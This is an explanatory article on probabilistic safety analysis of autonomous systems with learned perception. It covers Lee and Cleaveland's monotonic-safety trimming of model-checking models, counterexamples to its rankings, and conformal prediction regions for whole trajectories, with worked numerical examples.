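# Insup Lee and Matthew Cleaveland on probabilistic safety analysis and conformal prediction regions

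## The problem and the tools: safety probabilities and prediction regions

Probabilistic safety analysis estimates the chance that a machine will finish its task without an accident. Insup Lee, Matthew Cleaveland and their co-authors apply it to autonomous systems with learned components, such as object detectors or trajectory predictors, which are trained on data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Their recurring example is a car that drives towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network processes the camera images, and when it detects the obstacle, a hand-written controller applies the brakes. The questions are how likely the car is to stop in time and how far anyone can trust that estimate.

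The obvious way to estimate a car's chance of crashing is to run it many times and count the crashes. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, using the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and the object-detection network YOLOv3 as the detector. The car started 160 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 20 of 300 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 10% for the probability of a collision. The estimate is usable, but only for that starting distance and speed in that simulator. A starting distance of 130 metres would require a new batch of runs. If the car crashed only once in a million runs, 300 runs would almost certainly include no crashes.

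Lee is a professor of computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania and directs its PRECISE Center for embedded computing, which he co-founded in 2008, according to the profile page Penn Engineering's *Insup Lee*. He and George Pappas, also a professor at Penn, supervised Cleaveland's doctoral thesis. It contains a way to shrink a safety model by ranking its states from more to less safe, and a way to draw tighter error bounds around a predicted trajectory. (It also covers run-time monitors, programs that check a system while it operates.)

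In *Scalable and Risk-Aware Verification of Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cleaveland (2024) divides verification methods into two families. Probabilistic model checking exhaustively analyses a model of the system. If the engineers build the model correctly, the estimated chance of safety is provably conservative, meaning it is never higher than the true chance. However, the computation quickly becomes unmanageable. Statistical model checking draws sample runs and applies statistics to them. It can handle large systems, but its guarantees are weaker and may not be conservative. Conservatism matters because overestimating safety can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas underestimating it leads to some unnecessary caution.

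Why not simply measure how often the detector fails, and work from there? The trouble is that the detector operates in a closed loop, the whole cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and the world's response. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write the loop as four equations, one for each stage of a time step. With words in place of most of the symbols, they are:

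image = g(state, noise);  detection = h(image);  command = c(detection);  next state = f(state, command)

The state is the car's true distance and speed. The camera g produces an image from the state and noise. The detector h turns the image into a detection value, 1 for an obstacle and 0 for none, and the controller c turns that value into a braking command. The physics f then produces the next state and the cycle repeats, so a missed detection changes the next image. A single accuracy figure for the detector does not capture this feedback or three other features of the braking study. The chance of detection rises as the car gets closer. Successive frames tend to fail together because the weather and viewpoint barely change between them. A filter between the detector and controller lets the car brake only if at least two of the last three frames contain a detection.

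### A safety probability from four states

Probabilistic model checking replaces the loop with a finite set of states and computes the probability that a property, such as "no collision", holds. In an invented example, the car covers 15 metres between camera frames and needs 10 metres to stop. It has four possible states: Far (20 to 30 metres from the obstacle), Near (10 to 20 metres), Too late (less than 10 metres and still moving) and Stopped.

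| State | Detector | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | detects | 0.8 | Stopped |
| Far | misses | 0.2 | Near or Too late |
| Near | detects | 0.9 | Stopped |
| Near | misses | 0.1 | Too late |

The probabilities describe the detector, but the "or" in the second row arises because the model no longer contains the car's exact distance. After a miss, a car at 28 metres rolls on to 13 metres, which is Near, while a car at 22 metres rolls on to 7 metres, which is Too late. Both began in Far, so the model has to allow both moves, and it has no probability for either. Writing "50:50" would assume that cars are spread evenly across the cell, when they might always enter it at 22 metres. Having several possible next states without probabilities is called non-determinism.

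Cleaveland and colleagues build their braking model the same way, with cells that each cover a range of distances and a range of speeds. For each cell, they compute the region of all distances and speeds that a car starting anywhere in it could have one time step later, and add a transition to each cell that this region touches.

To get a probability out of such a model, something has to settle the open choices. A rule that does so is a scheduler. The toy model has two. If the scheduler sends the missed car from Far to Near, the chance of safety from Far is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it sends the car to Too late, the chance is 0.8. In the notation of the field, with ψ for the safety property and σ for a scheduler, the quantity that matters is

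Pr_min(ψ) = the minimum over all σ of Pr_σ(ψ),

which here is 0.8. No car that starts anywhere in Far does worse than that, so 0.8 is a conservative estimate for all of them. It undersells the car at 28 metres by 18 percentage points.

Whether to take the minimum or the maximum depends on what the choice represents. In the braking model, nobody chooses the open move. It represents uncertainty about where in the cell the car is, so the safe approach is to assume the worst and take the minimum. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the same mathematics for a robot on a grid of six squares, which can go east or southeast from one of them. The robot's controller makes that choice, so a designer looks for the scheduler with the highest chance of reaching the goal.

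A model checker can find the worst scheduler by working backwards, without listing them all. Near has value 0.9 and Too late has value 0, so Far has value 0.8 + 0.2 × min(0.9, 0) = 0.8. The amount of computation still grows with the number of states and transitions. Splitting Far at 25 metres would remove the non-determinism from the toy model and give the exact answers, 0.8 below 25 metres and 0.98 above. But in a model with distance and speed, halving the width of the cells in both directions quadruples their number, and most will still straddle some boundary one step later.

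Some very large models can still be checked. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that worked on models of more than ten billion states because the models were so regular. For systems with learned perception, Cleaveland and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to non-determinism. Even a deliberately small version of their braking model, starting 9 metres from the obstacle at 1.2 metres per second, has 11,664 schedulers.

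Sampling avoids the exhaustive computation, but non-determinism is a problem there too. Statistical model checking estimates a probability from random simulations, and it works best on models whose every move has a probability. Where there are open choices, someone has to pick a scheduler before the simulation can run. Lightweight scheduler sampling picks n schedulers at random, estimates the chance of safety under each, and returns the lowest. With n = 1, the toy model gives 0.98 half the time, which is too high for a car at 22 metres. With n = 10, the chance of missing the bad scheduler falls to about one in a thousand, but only because the model has just two schedulers. The chance is much higher when the worst scheduler is one of thousands. Simulation error aside, the method can only overestimate safety. The statistics can add further errors. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in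 *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed the available tools and found that many produce incorrect results more often than their stated error rates allow.

The exhaustive minimum can also be too high, because it accounts for uncertainty about the cells but relies on the detection probabilities being correct. If fog cuts the real chance of detection in Far from 0.8 to 0.6, a car at 22 metres stops in time with probability 0.6, so the "conservative" 0.8 is an overestimate. The definition that Cleaveland and colleagues use in 2025 explicitly requires the minimum in the model to be no higher than the probability of safety in the true system, including the detector.

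### An error bound from calibration data

Conformal prediction bounds the errors of a single predictor, which it treats as a black box. For example, a car driving among pedestrians may use a trained network to predict where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and the car's planner needs to know how far off that prediction may be. Conformal prediction bounds this error without a model of the car or the street. Cleaveland, quoted in *Overcoming the Odds* (Scheffler, 2024), stresses that it works "on top of any existing method" for predicting what pedestrians will do.

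The variant that Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, start from is split conformal prediction. The engineer picks a tolerable failure probability δ and sets aside k examples that played no part in training, the calibration data. For each one the engineer runs the predictor and records a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. For pedestrians it is the distance between the predicted and the actual position. The engineer then sorts the k scores and takes the p-th smallest, where

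p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score C. The score of a new example is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. A circle of radius C around the predicted point is therefore a prediction region: it contains the pedestrian's true position with at least that probability.

With k = 99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error were 0.6 metres, the planner would keep the car out of a circle of radius 0.6 metres around the predicted point.

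The proof works by counting ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the 99 old ones, and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100. It is at most C exactly when it ranks among the lowest 95, which has a probability of 95 in 100. The argument does not depend on how the predictor works or how good it is, so even a bad predictor gets a valid region, though a large one.

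The method needs a minimum amount of data. With 18 scores and δ = 0.05, the formula requires the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the region becomes infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general condition for a finite region as k ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. This requires at least 19 scores for a 5% failure probability and 999,999 for one in a million, so rare events limit this method as they do plain simulation.

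The step "nothing distinguishes it from them" relies on the first condition of the guarantee, which is that the scores must be exchangeable. This means that their joint distribution stays the same when the examples are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive positions of the same pedestrian are not, because each depends on the one before, so regions over many time steps use whole trajectories as calibration data. Exchangeability can also fail when circumstances change. For example, scores collected in a simulator may not be exchangeable with scores from a real street.

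The second condition is that the 95% is an average over both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new case. In practice an engineer calibrates once and then uses the same C for years, so coverage, the proportion of new cases that fall inside the region, depends on that one calibration set. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) study how much it varies in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. For independent scores from a continuous distribution, coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With 99 scores and the 95th smallest as threshold, it is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95%. Yet a little over four calibration sets in ten produce a threshold with true coverage below 95%, and about one in forty produces less than 90%. Coverage varies more with smaller sets. With 30 scores and a target of 90%, Ramos and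 colleagues find a probability of about 0.15 that coverage is below 85%, and about 0.04 that it is below 80%.

More calibration data narrows this spread. An engineer can also guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold, which makes the circle larger. Lindemann and colleagues describe several ways to calculate such a threshold. For 99 independent scores, the beta distribution implies that taking the 98th smallest instead of the 95th leaves only about a 4% chance of coverage below 95%.

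The averaging over new cases is harder to remove. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten walk steadily and the region contains their true position 99% of the time, while the tenth runs or turns suddenly and the region contains theirs 59% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, so the guarantee holds. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that coverage is 95% for each kind of input separately, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the deviation from it as something to measure in each application. As Lindemann and colleagues note, no method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs. Engineers can enlarge the circle for inputs on which the predictor tends to be less accurate, for instance by dividing each error by an estimate of its typical size before sorting. The runner then gets a larger circle,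 but the 95% is still an average over all pedestrians.

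## Monotonic safety: ranking states to simplify the model

After a missed detection in the four-state braking model, the worst scheduler sends the car from Far to Too late instead of Near. An engineer could predict that choice without any computation, because a moving car is worse off close to the obstacle than farther away. Cleaveland and colleagues call this kind of assumption "monotonic safety" and use it to shrink the model. The engineer ranks some of the states by how likely the car is to stay safe from each one. In a step called "trimming", a program then deletes each non-deterministic transition that has a lower-ranked alternative, so the model checker has fewer schedulers to consider.

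### Ranking and trimming

The ranking rules for the braking system are that a car farther from the obstacle is at least as safe as a closer one at the same speed, and a slower car is at least as safe as a faster one at the same distance. The second case study is a set of water tanks that drain steadily while a controller refills them from a single source, one tank at a time. A tank fails if it runs empty or overflows, so the rule is that moving its water level towards the middle never makes it less safe.

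A ranking does not have to compare every pair of states. The two braking rules do not determine whether a car at 30 metres and 15 metres per second is safer than one at 20 metres and 10 metres per second, so the method leaves such pairs unranked. Engineers can combine several rules as long as they do not contradict each other. Rules can come from the safety property itself, since a car far from the obstacle is far from violating "no collision". The speed rule came from the observation that a faster car closes more of the distance to the obstacle before the next step.

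Stated exactly, if state s1 ranks above state s2, then

Pr_σ(ψ, starting from s1) ≥ Pr_σ(ψ, starting from s2) for every worst scheduler σ,

where ψ is the safety property and a worst scheduler is any that attains the minimum Pr_min(ψ). Trimming looks at one state at a time. If, for the same detector output, the state has open transitions to both s1 and s2, the program deletes the one to s1.

In the four-state model, this removes the move from Far to Near after a miss. One scheduler remains, and the chance of safety from Far is still 0.8. The reduction is larger on a grid of distances and speeds. If the car could move next into any cell of a two-by-two block, the nearer, faster cell ranks below the other three, so three of the four transitions disappear. Ten states with four possible moves each allow more than a million schedulers. Trimming leaves one and doesn't change the detector's probabilities.

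### Why the minimum does not change

If the ranking is correct, trimming does not change Pr_min(ψ). Trimming only removes schedulers, so it cannot lower the minimum. Proving that it cannot raise the minimum either requires showing that at least one scheduler that attains the minimum remains.

Take a worst scheduler σ that uses a deleted transition, from state s to s1. Let σ′ be the same scheduler except that it goes from s to s2. Cleaveland and colleagues split the safe runs into those that avoid s and those that pass through it:

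Pr_σ(ψ) = Pr_σ(ψ and never visiting s) + Pr_σ(visiting s) × Pr_σ(ψ, starting from s)

The two schedulers agree everywhere except at s, so the first term and the chance of visiting s are the same for both, and only the last factor can differ. Under σ it equals the chance of safety from s1, and under σ′ it equals the chance from s2, which is no higher if the ranking is true. So σ′ is no safer than σ. Since σ was a worst scheduler, the two must be equally safe, and σ′ is still available after trimming. We can then repeat the argument at the next state, because every worst scheduler of the trimmed model is also a worst scheduler of the original.

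The proof assumes that the model has no infinite paths. This matters because the ranking compares s1 and s2 under σ, while the proof uses the chance of safety from s2 under σ′. That chance is the same under both schedulers only if the car cannot return to s, the one state where they differ.

Trimming can give the wrong answer when a model contains a loop. Suppose a car at a junction can drive on, which ends in a crash half the time, or wait and return to the junction. The worst scheduler drives on, so the minimum chance of safety is 0.5. Under that scheduler, waiting only postpones the drive, so both options have a 0.5 chance of safety, and "drive on" can be ranked above "wait" because the ranking allows ties. But trimming then deletes "drive on", so the car waits forever and never crashes, and the minimum rises from 0.5 to 1. The braking model has no such loops because the car eventually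 stops or collides, and neither does the tank model, which runs for a fixed number of steps.

### Why sampling needs a stronger assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues also apply trimming to lightweight scheduler sampling, the method that tests only n randomly drawn schedulers. A scheduler for a large model would normally need a table with an entry for every state. The method avoids this by representing each scheduler as a single 32-bit number, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. When a simulation reaches a state with k open moves, the program uses a hash function to turn the scheduler's number and the state into another number, divides that by k, and uses the remainder to select the move. The same scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the program doesn't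 have to store those choices.

Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez introduced the method in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) and listed as a limitation that it samples only a subset of the possible schedulers. A 32-bit number can represent about 4.3 billion schedulers, and many models have more. According to *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the effort needed to find a nearly optimal scheduler depends on the share of schedulers that are nearly optimal. That share is usually unknown, and D'Argenio and colleagues point out that calculating it essentially means solving the original problem. They add that knowledge of the system can help bias the draw towards good candidates, although no fixed bias helps on every model. Trimming is an extreme bias of this kind because it reduces the chance of drawing a deleted move to zero.

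For exact model checking, the ranking needs to hold only under the worst schedulers. Sampling mostly draws other schedulers, and its result depends on which ones it draws, so Cleaveland and colleagues require the ranking to hold under every scheduler. Their proof pairs each drawn scheduler with a trimmed copy that makes the lowest-ranked move at the trimmed state. No copy is safer than its original, so the lowest result among n copies is no higher than the lowest among the n originals.

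The deletion rule is also stricter for sampling. The program trims a state only if one next state ranks below all the others, and then it deletes all the others. Suppose a state has three open moves, with chances of safety of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the engineer has ranked only the second above the first. Deleting the 0.9 move would not change the exact minimum, but a random draw would then pick the 1.0 move half the time instead of a third of the time, so the sampled estimate could rise.

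"Conservative" has a weaker meaning here than in exact model checking. The theorem guarantees that trimmed estimates tend to be no higher than untrimmed ones, but both can still exceed the true minimum if n is too small.

### When closer or faster is safer

Cleaveland and colleagues give a counterexample to each ranking rule, although the rules sound obvious. In the first, a car travels at 11 metres per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared when it detects the obstacle. It gets one unfiltered detector reading per second. The chance of detection at distance d, rounded up to a whole metre, is 1 − d/20. In each step the car moves at its current speed, and braking reduces its speed only for the next step.

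Start the car at 13 metres. It detects the obstacle with probability 0.35. After one second it is at 2 metres, travelling at 1 metre per second if it braked and still at 11 if it did not, in which case it crashes. The slowed car has one more chance. With probability 0.9 it detects the obstacle and comes to rest at 1 metre, and otherwise it rolls into the obstacle. The chance of safety is

0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315.

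Now start it at 14 metres. The first detection has a probability of only 0.30, and a miss again means a crash. After a detection, the car is at 3 metres and 1 metre per second, with room for two more attempts. The first succeeds with probability 0.85 and the second, at 2 metres, with probability 0.9. The chance of safety is

0.30 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.9) = 0.2955.

The extra metre raises the chance of success in the last few metres from 0.9 to 0.985, but it also makes the crucial first detection less likely, and that effect is larger. The result depends on how steeply the chance of detection falls with distance. If that chance is 1 − d/40, the order reverses and 14 metres is safer, by about 0.648 to 0.641. An engineer would need to know the detector's behaviour quite precisely to tell which case applies.

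A faster car can also be safer than a slower one. The controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking, based on the time before a collision and how much room the car has to stop. In the second counterexample, braking is strong within 11 metres of the obstacle and weak beyond that, and every detection has a probability of 0.5. A car that starts 20 metres away stays safe with probability 0.5 at 9 metres per second, but only 0.344 at 8 metres per second. This is because after one second the faster car is 11 metres away and can brake hard, while the slower car is still 12 metres away and can only brake weakly.

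The counterexample for the tanks is a 100-unit tank that loses 3 units per step and gains 40 when the controller fills it. Its sensor reports "empty" with probability 0.4 and "full" with probability 0.6, whatever the level. Over four steps, a tank that starts at 10 units stays within bounds with probability 0.691, while one that starts at 40 units does so with probability 0.475 because two fillings make it overflow.

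### Speed and accuracy in the experiments

To build the detector model for the braking system, Cleaveland and colleagues ran 500 drives at constant speed in the CARLA simulator, starting 200 metres from the obstacle. The drives produced 180,500 data points, each pairing a distance with a YOLOv3 output. In the model, the chance of detection depends on the distance, in 10-metre bins, and on the three previous outputs. The team then used the model checker PRISM to compute the minimum chance of safety, with and without trimming.

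They compared the trimmed models with the earlier set of 300 simulated drives, which had 20 crashes. For the same starting distance and speed, trimmed models with a range of cell sizes gave a lower chance of safety than the simulation did. For other starting distances and speeds, trimming cut the computing time by about a factor of ten, and the results stayed close to those of the untrimmed model. To check the direction of the ranking, they also trimmed the model using the reverse rules, keeping the moves to farther and slower states. This gave very high chances of safety, as it should if the original rules are mostly right.

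Trimming saved even more time on the water tanks. Several untrimmed models took more than an hour, and trimming made the computation up to a hundred times faster with very similar results. The tank models used random error, with occasional false readings of "full" or "empty", in place of a trained perception network.

The sampling experiments compared the untrimmed braking model under ten schedulers with the trimmed model under ten schedulers and then under one. Each entry gives the estimated chance of safety, averaged over ten repetitions, and the computing time.

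| Start | Untrimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 10 schedulers | Trimmed, 1 scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m, 14 m/s | 0.991 in 171 s | 0.919 in 201 s | 0.962 in 15 s |
| 130 m, 18 m/s | 0.962 in 603 s | 0.802 in 179 s | 0.831 in 11 s |

Lower estimates are better here, provided the ranking is true, because sampling tends to overestimate the minimum. One trimmed scheduler gave a lower estimate than the lowest of ten untrimmed ones, in less than a tenth of the time. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer schedulers, since at 14 metres per second, ten trimmed schedulers took slightly longer than ten untrimmed ones. Each individual estimate has an error of up to 0.05 at 80% confidence. The difference between 0.991 and 0.962 is within that margin, though averaging reduces the error, while the difference of 0.131 in the second row is well outside it.

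### The check on small models

None of these results shows whether the ranking is true. Testing it directly requires comparing the ranked states under every scheduler, which is impossible for large models. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore built two small ones to test: the braking model, which has 11,664 schedulers, and a model of a single 30-unit tank, which has 1,024.

| Model | Minimum chance of safety, untrimmed | Minimum chance of safety, trimmed |
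|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| One water tank | 0.261 | 0.303 |

Trimming raised the minimum in both models, so it was not conservative in either. In the braking model, the increase lowers the computed worst-case chance of a collision from 1.4% to 1.0%, a drop of more than a quarter. By the theorem, the two minimums would have been equal if the ranking had been true under the worst schedulers. So even the weaker of the two assumptions, the one for exact model checking, is false in these models.

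Cleaveland and colleagues then counted how often the ranking held. In the braking model, trimming relied on 17 pairs of states. The ranking held under all 11,664 schedulers for 15 pairs, but under only 50% and 66% of schedulers for the other two. They suspect these two pairs lie near the boundaries between braking modes, as in the second counterexample. In the tank model, the ranking held under every scheduler for two of the five pairs, those closest to empty and to full. For the three pairs nearer the middle, it held under 81% to 93% of schedulers.

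These percentages are more reassuring for sampling than for exact model checking. The ranking will usually hold under a randomly drawn scheduler, which helps to explain the low estimates in the sampling experiments. But the exact minimum depends only on the worst schedulers, so a ranking that holds under 11,663 of the 11,664 schedulers could still give too high a minimum if the one exception is the worst.

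The method can be conservative in CARLA but not in the small models because the two tests compare its result with different values. The CARLA test uses the chance of safety in simulation, while the small-model test uses the untrimmed model's minimum. The untrimmed model usually underestimates safety, as it did for the car at 28 metres in the four-state example. Trimming with a slightly wrong ranking can therefore raise the result above the untrimmed minimum while leaving it below the chance of safety in simulation.

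The comparison with simulation is useful evidence, but it covers only one starting distance and speed. Its 95% confidence interval is six percentage points wide, too wide to detect an error of 0.4 points like the one in the small braking model. The comparison also can't be made for very rare crashes. In the abstract of his thesis, Cleaveland describes the method as reducing complexity "while preserving conservatism". That is proved only for rankings that are true, and engineers have no efficient way to confirm that theirs is.

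Cleaveland and colleagues leave for future work a bound on the loss from a wrong ranking. Without one, an engineer could be more cautious and leave pairs of states near a braking boundary unranked, which the definitions allow. The model would then keep more of its non-determinism and take longer to check. In its 2025 study of detector models, the group cites the monotonic-safety paper for the standard grid of distances and speeds, and keeps the non-determinism in the model.

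Another option is a ranking that assumes less. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) rank states by risk while the car is driving, and they cite monotonic safety as a similar idea. A second neural network estimates which true states could lie behind the current perception output, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. The ranking only has to satisfy a condition on a single step: any action that keeps the riskier state within a safe set must also keep the less risky one there. This condition doesn't involve the chance of detecting something later, so the first counterexample does not apply. They still had to tune their risk measure by trial and error to meet the condition. In CARLA, the correction prevented 33 of 45 failures in lane keeping and car following. They traced the other 12 to true states that the second network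 had left out of its estimate.

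## Prediction regions for whole trajectories

Conformal prediction does not require a ranking of states, but its basic form bounds only one prediction at a time. A car that plans 2.5 seconds ahead needs bounds on a pedestrian's position throughout that period. Suppose the planner draws 20 circles, one per time step, and each contains the pedestrian with probability 95%. If the misses are independent, the probability that all 20 contain the pedestrian is only 36%.

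### A separate region for each time step

The older solution is to make each circle more reliable than the whole trajectory needs to be. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the T time steps and calibrate each circle at confidence 1 − δ/T. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step, which is at most δ. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, describes an earlier forecasting method that does the same, and notes that the correction needs no assumption about how the errors at different steps are related.

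This approach needs a lot of data. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each circle has to hold with probability 99.75%, which takes at least 399 calibration trajectories instead of the 19 needed for 95%. With 399 to 798 trajectories, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. At 50 steps the minimum rises to 999 trajectories, and with fewer the circles are infinitely large. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) raises this objection and adds that it is unclear how to apply the correction to the long series studied there.

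The circles can also be larger than necessary when misses at different steps tend to occur together. If the misses were independent, 20 circles at 99.75% would all contain the pedestrian with probability 95.1%, almost exactly the target. But a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will probably be outside several circles in a row. The union bound counts each of those misses separately, although the guarantee has failed only once.

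### One score for the whole trajectory

In 2024, Cleaveland and colleagues published a method that avoids the sum. It gives each trajectory a single nonconformity score:

R = max(α1R1, ..., αTRT)

Here Rt is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at step t, and αt is a weight for that step. The engineer runs split conformal prediction once on these scores, with the full failure probability δ, to obtain a threshold C. If a new trajectory's score is at most C, every αtRt is at most C, so the error at each step is at most C/αt. Circles with radii C/α1, ..., C/αT around the predicted positions therefore all contain the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − δ. This calibration again needs at least 19 trajectories, plus however many the engineer uses to choose the weights.

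The weights matter because predictions usually get worse with time. If a predictor always misses by 1 metre at the first step and 4 metres at the second, equal weights of 0.5 give every trajectory a score of max(0.5, 2) = 2, so C is 2 and both radii are 4 metres. The first circle is then four times as wide as it needs to be. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both weighted errors are 0.8, so C is 0.8 and the radii are 1 and 4 metres.

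Cleaveland and colleagues look for the weights that minimize C. They require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, since otherwise setting them all to zero would give C = 0. Even one zero weight would make the radius for that step infinite, but they prove that the optimal weights are all positive as long as no prediction is perfect. If a step had zero weight, moving a little weight to it from the others would lower every score.

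The engineer has to choose the weights on one part of the calibration data and compute C on the rest. If the same 50 trajectories were used for both, the optimisation would pick weights that make those 50 scores low, while the new pedestrian would have no influence on the weights. The new score would then tend to rank higher than the others, so the scores would not be exchangeable and coverage could fall below 95%. With separate data, the weights are fixed before calibration begins, so the usual proof applies and bad weights, like a bad predictor, only make the circles larger.

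### Solving for the weights

The optimisation problem is to choose weights that minimise the 1 − δ quantile of the scores. For δ = 0.05, this is the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. Solvers work very well on linear programs, which minimise a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Neither the maximum in the score nor the quantile has that form, so Cleaveland and colleagues rewrite both.

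For the maximum, they first use binary variables. For each trajectory, the score R has to satisfy

R ≥ αtRt for every step t,

R ≤ αtRt + (1 − bt)M for every step t,

where M is a large number, each bt is 0 or 1, and exactly one of them is 1. The first line puts R at or above every weighted error. In the second, M makes the upper limit irrelevant except at the step with bt = 1, where R can't exceed the weighted error. The only value that satisfies both lines is the maximum. This is exact, but it takes one binary variable per trajectory and step, or 1,000 for 50 trajectories of 20 steps, and the solver may have to search through many combinations of them.

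Their second theorem shows that dropping the second line and all the binary variables leaves the optimal value unchanged, even though each R can then be larger than the maximum. Removing constraints cannot raise the optimal value. It does not lower it either, because any solution of the simplified problem becomes a solution of the original when each R is reduced to the true maximum and the weights are kept. This change raises no score, so it does not raise the quantile, and the original problem can do at least as well. The theorem covers only the optimal value, since several sets of weights may achieve it.

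The quantile is itself the solution of a small linear program, which finds the number q that minimises a total penalty. The penalty is 1 − δ for each unit by which a score exceeds q and δ for each unit by which a score falls below it. With δ = 0.05, a unit above q is penalised 19 times as heavily as a unit below, and the total is lowest when about 5% of the scores are above q. But the weights have to be chosen to minimise q, so one minimisation is nested inside another.

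To get rid of the inner problem, Cleaveland and colleagues replace it with its optimality conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold exactly when q is optimal. Most of them are linear. The exceptions have the form

u × e = 0, with u ≥ 0 and e ≥ 0,

where e is the amount by which a score lies above q (or, in a second set of conditions, below it) and u is an auxiliary variable. This is a complementarity condition: at least one of the two numbers has to be zero. If a score is above q, its e is positive, so its u must be zero, and the linear conditions then assign that trajectory a value of −0.95. A score below q gets +0.05 in the same way. Another condition makes these values add up to zero, so with 100 trajectories, 5 scores above q balance 95 below it.

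The result is a linear complementarity program, which is not a linear program, although the paper's abstract calls it an "LP". In a linear program, the point halfway between two permitted solutions is always permitted, and solvers rely on this. Here u = 1, e = 0 and u = 0, e = 1 are both permitted, but halfway between them u and e are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25 instead of the required 0. Dropping the binary variables simplifies the maximum, but the solver still has to work out which trajectories belong above q and which below.

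### What the program minimises

A small C is not quite the same thing as small circles. Since the radius rt equals C/αt, each weight equals C/rt, and because the weights add up to one,

C = 1 / (1/r1 + ... + 1/rT).

This is the harmonic mean of the radii, divided by T. So the program minimises the harmonic mean rather than the average radius or the total area. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest radii.

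The difference affects which trajectories the program leaves out. Once it has selected the trajectories the circles must contain, the best radius at each step is the largest error among them. With 50 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the program leaves out the two whose removal reduces the harmonic mean the most. In an invented example with three pedestrians and two time steps, the program can leave out one person. Ana's errors are 1 and 3 metres, Ben's are 2 and 1, and Cara's are 1 and 9.

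| Left out | Radii (metres) | C | Average radius (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 and 9 | 1.64 | 5.5 |
| Ben | 1 and 9 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| Cara | 2 and 3 | 1.20 | 2.5 |

The program leaves out Ben, whose error never exceeds 2 metres, and keeps Cara, who has an error of 9. Leaving out Cara instead would halve the average radius and reduce the total area of the circles by a factor of six. The program leaves out Ben because shrinking the first circle from 2 metres to 1 lowers the harmonic mean more than shrinking the second from 9 to 3. Calibration on the second part of the data then multiplies all the radii by the same factor, so it cannot correct their proportions.

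### Pedestrians and a fighter jet

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with the union bound in two simulated settings, targeting 95% coverage in both. The first used pedestrians from the ORCA crowd simulator. A neural network observed each pedestrian for 2.5 seconds and predicted the next 2.5 seconds in 20 steps. They used 50 of the 1,291 trajectories to choose the weights, 596 for calibration and the rest for testing. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random splits.

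Average coverage was 95.58% with the weighted score and 99.45% with the union bound, and the circles from the weighted score were much smaller. In one run, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, so the last circle was about 18 times as wide as the first.

The union bound's regions failed for 0.55% of trajectories, about a ninth of what the target allows. Part of the gap comes from rounding. With around 600 trajectories, the rule must use the largest error at each step. A new error has about a one in 600 chance of exceeding it, so the chances over 20 steps add up to little more than 3%. Most of the remaining gap comes from repeated misses for the same pedestrian at different steps.

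The relaxed program took 0.207 seconds on average and the version with binary variables took 0.525. Their optimal values differed by about two billionths, which is well within the solver's tolerance and consistent with the theorem.

In the second setting, a network predicted the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet during manoeuvres to avoid the ground, again for 2.5 seconds but in 25 steps. Coverage was 95.3% with the weighted score and 99.3% with the union bound. The weighted score again gave smaller regions, but the improvement was less than for pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the error distributions. The weighted method depends on errors near the 95th percentile, while the union bound depends on the 99.75th percentile for pedestrians and the 99.8th for the jet. A few of the pedestrian errors are very large, so the values at the two percentiles are further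 apart than they are for the jet.

The team also used the jet experiment to test how to divide the data. Out of 1,000 calibration trajectories, they used 100, 200 or 400 to choose the weights. Using more made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer trajectories for calibration, so coverage varied more between runs. The standard deviation of coverage was 0.77 percentage points when 100 trajectories were used for the weights and 0.95 when 400 were. Average coverage was 95.3% in all three cases, so the choice made little difference in this experiment.

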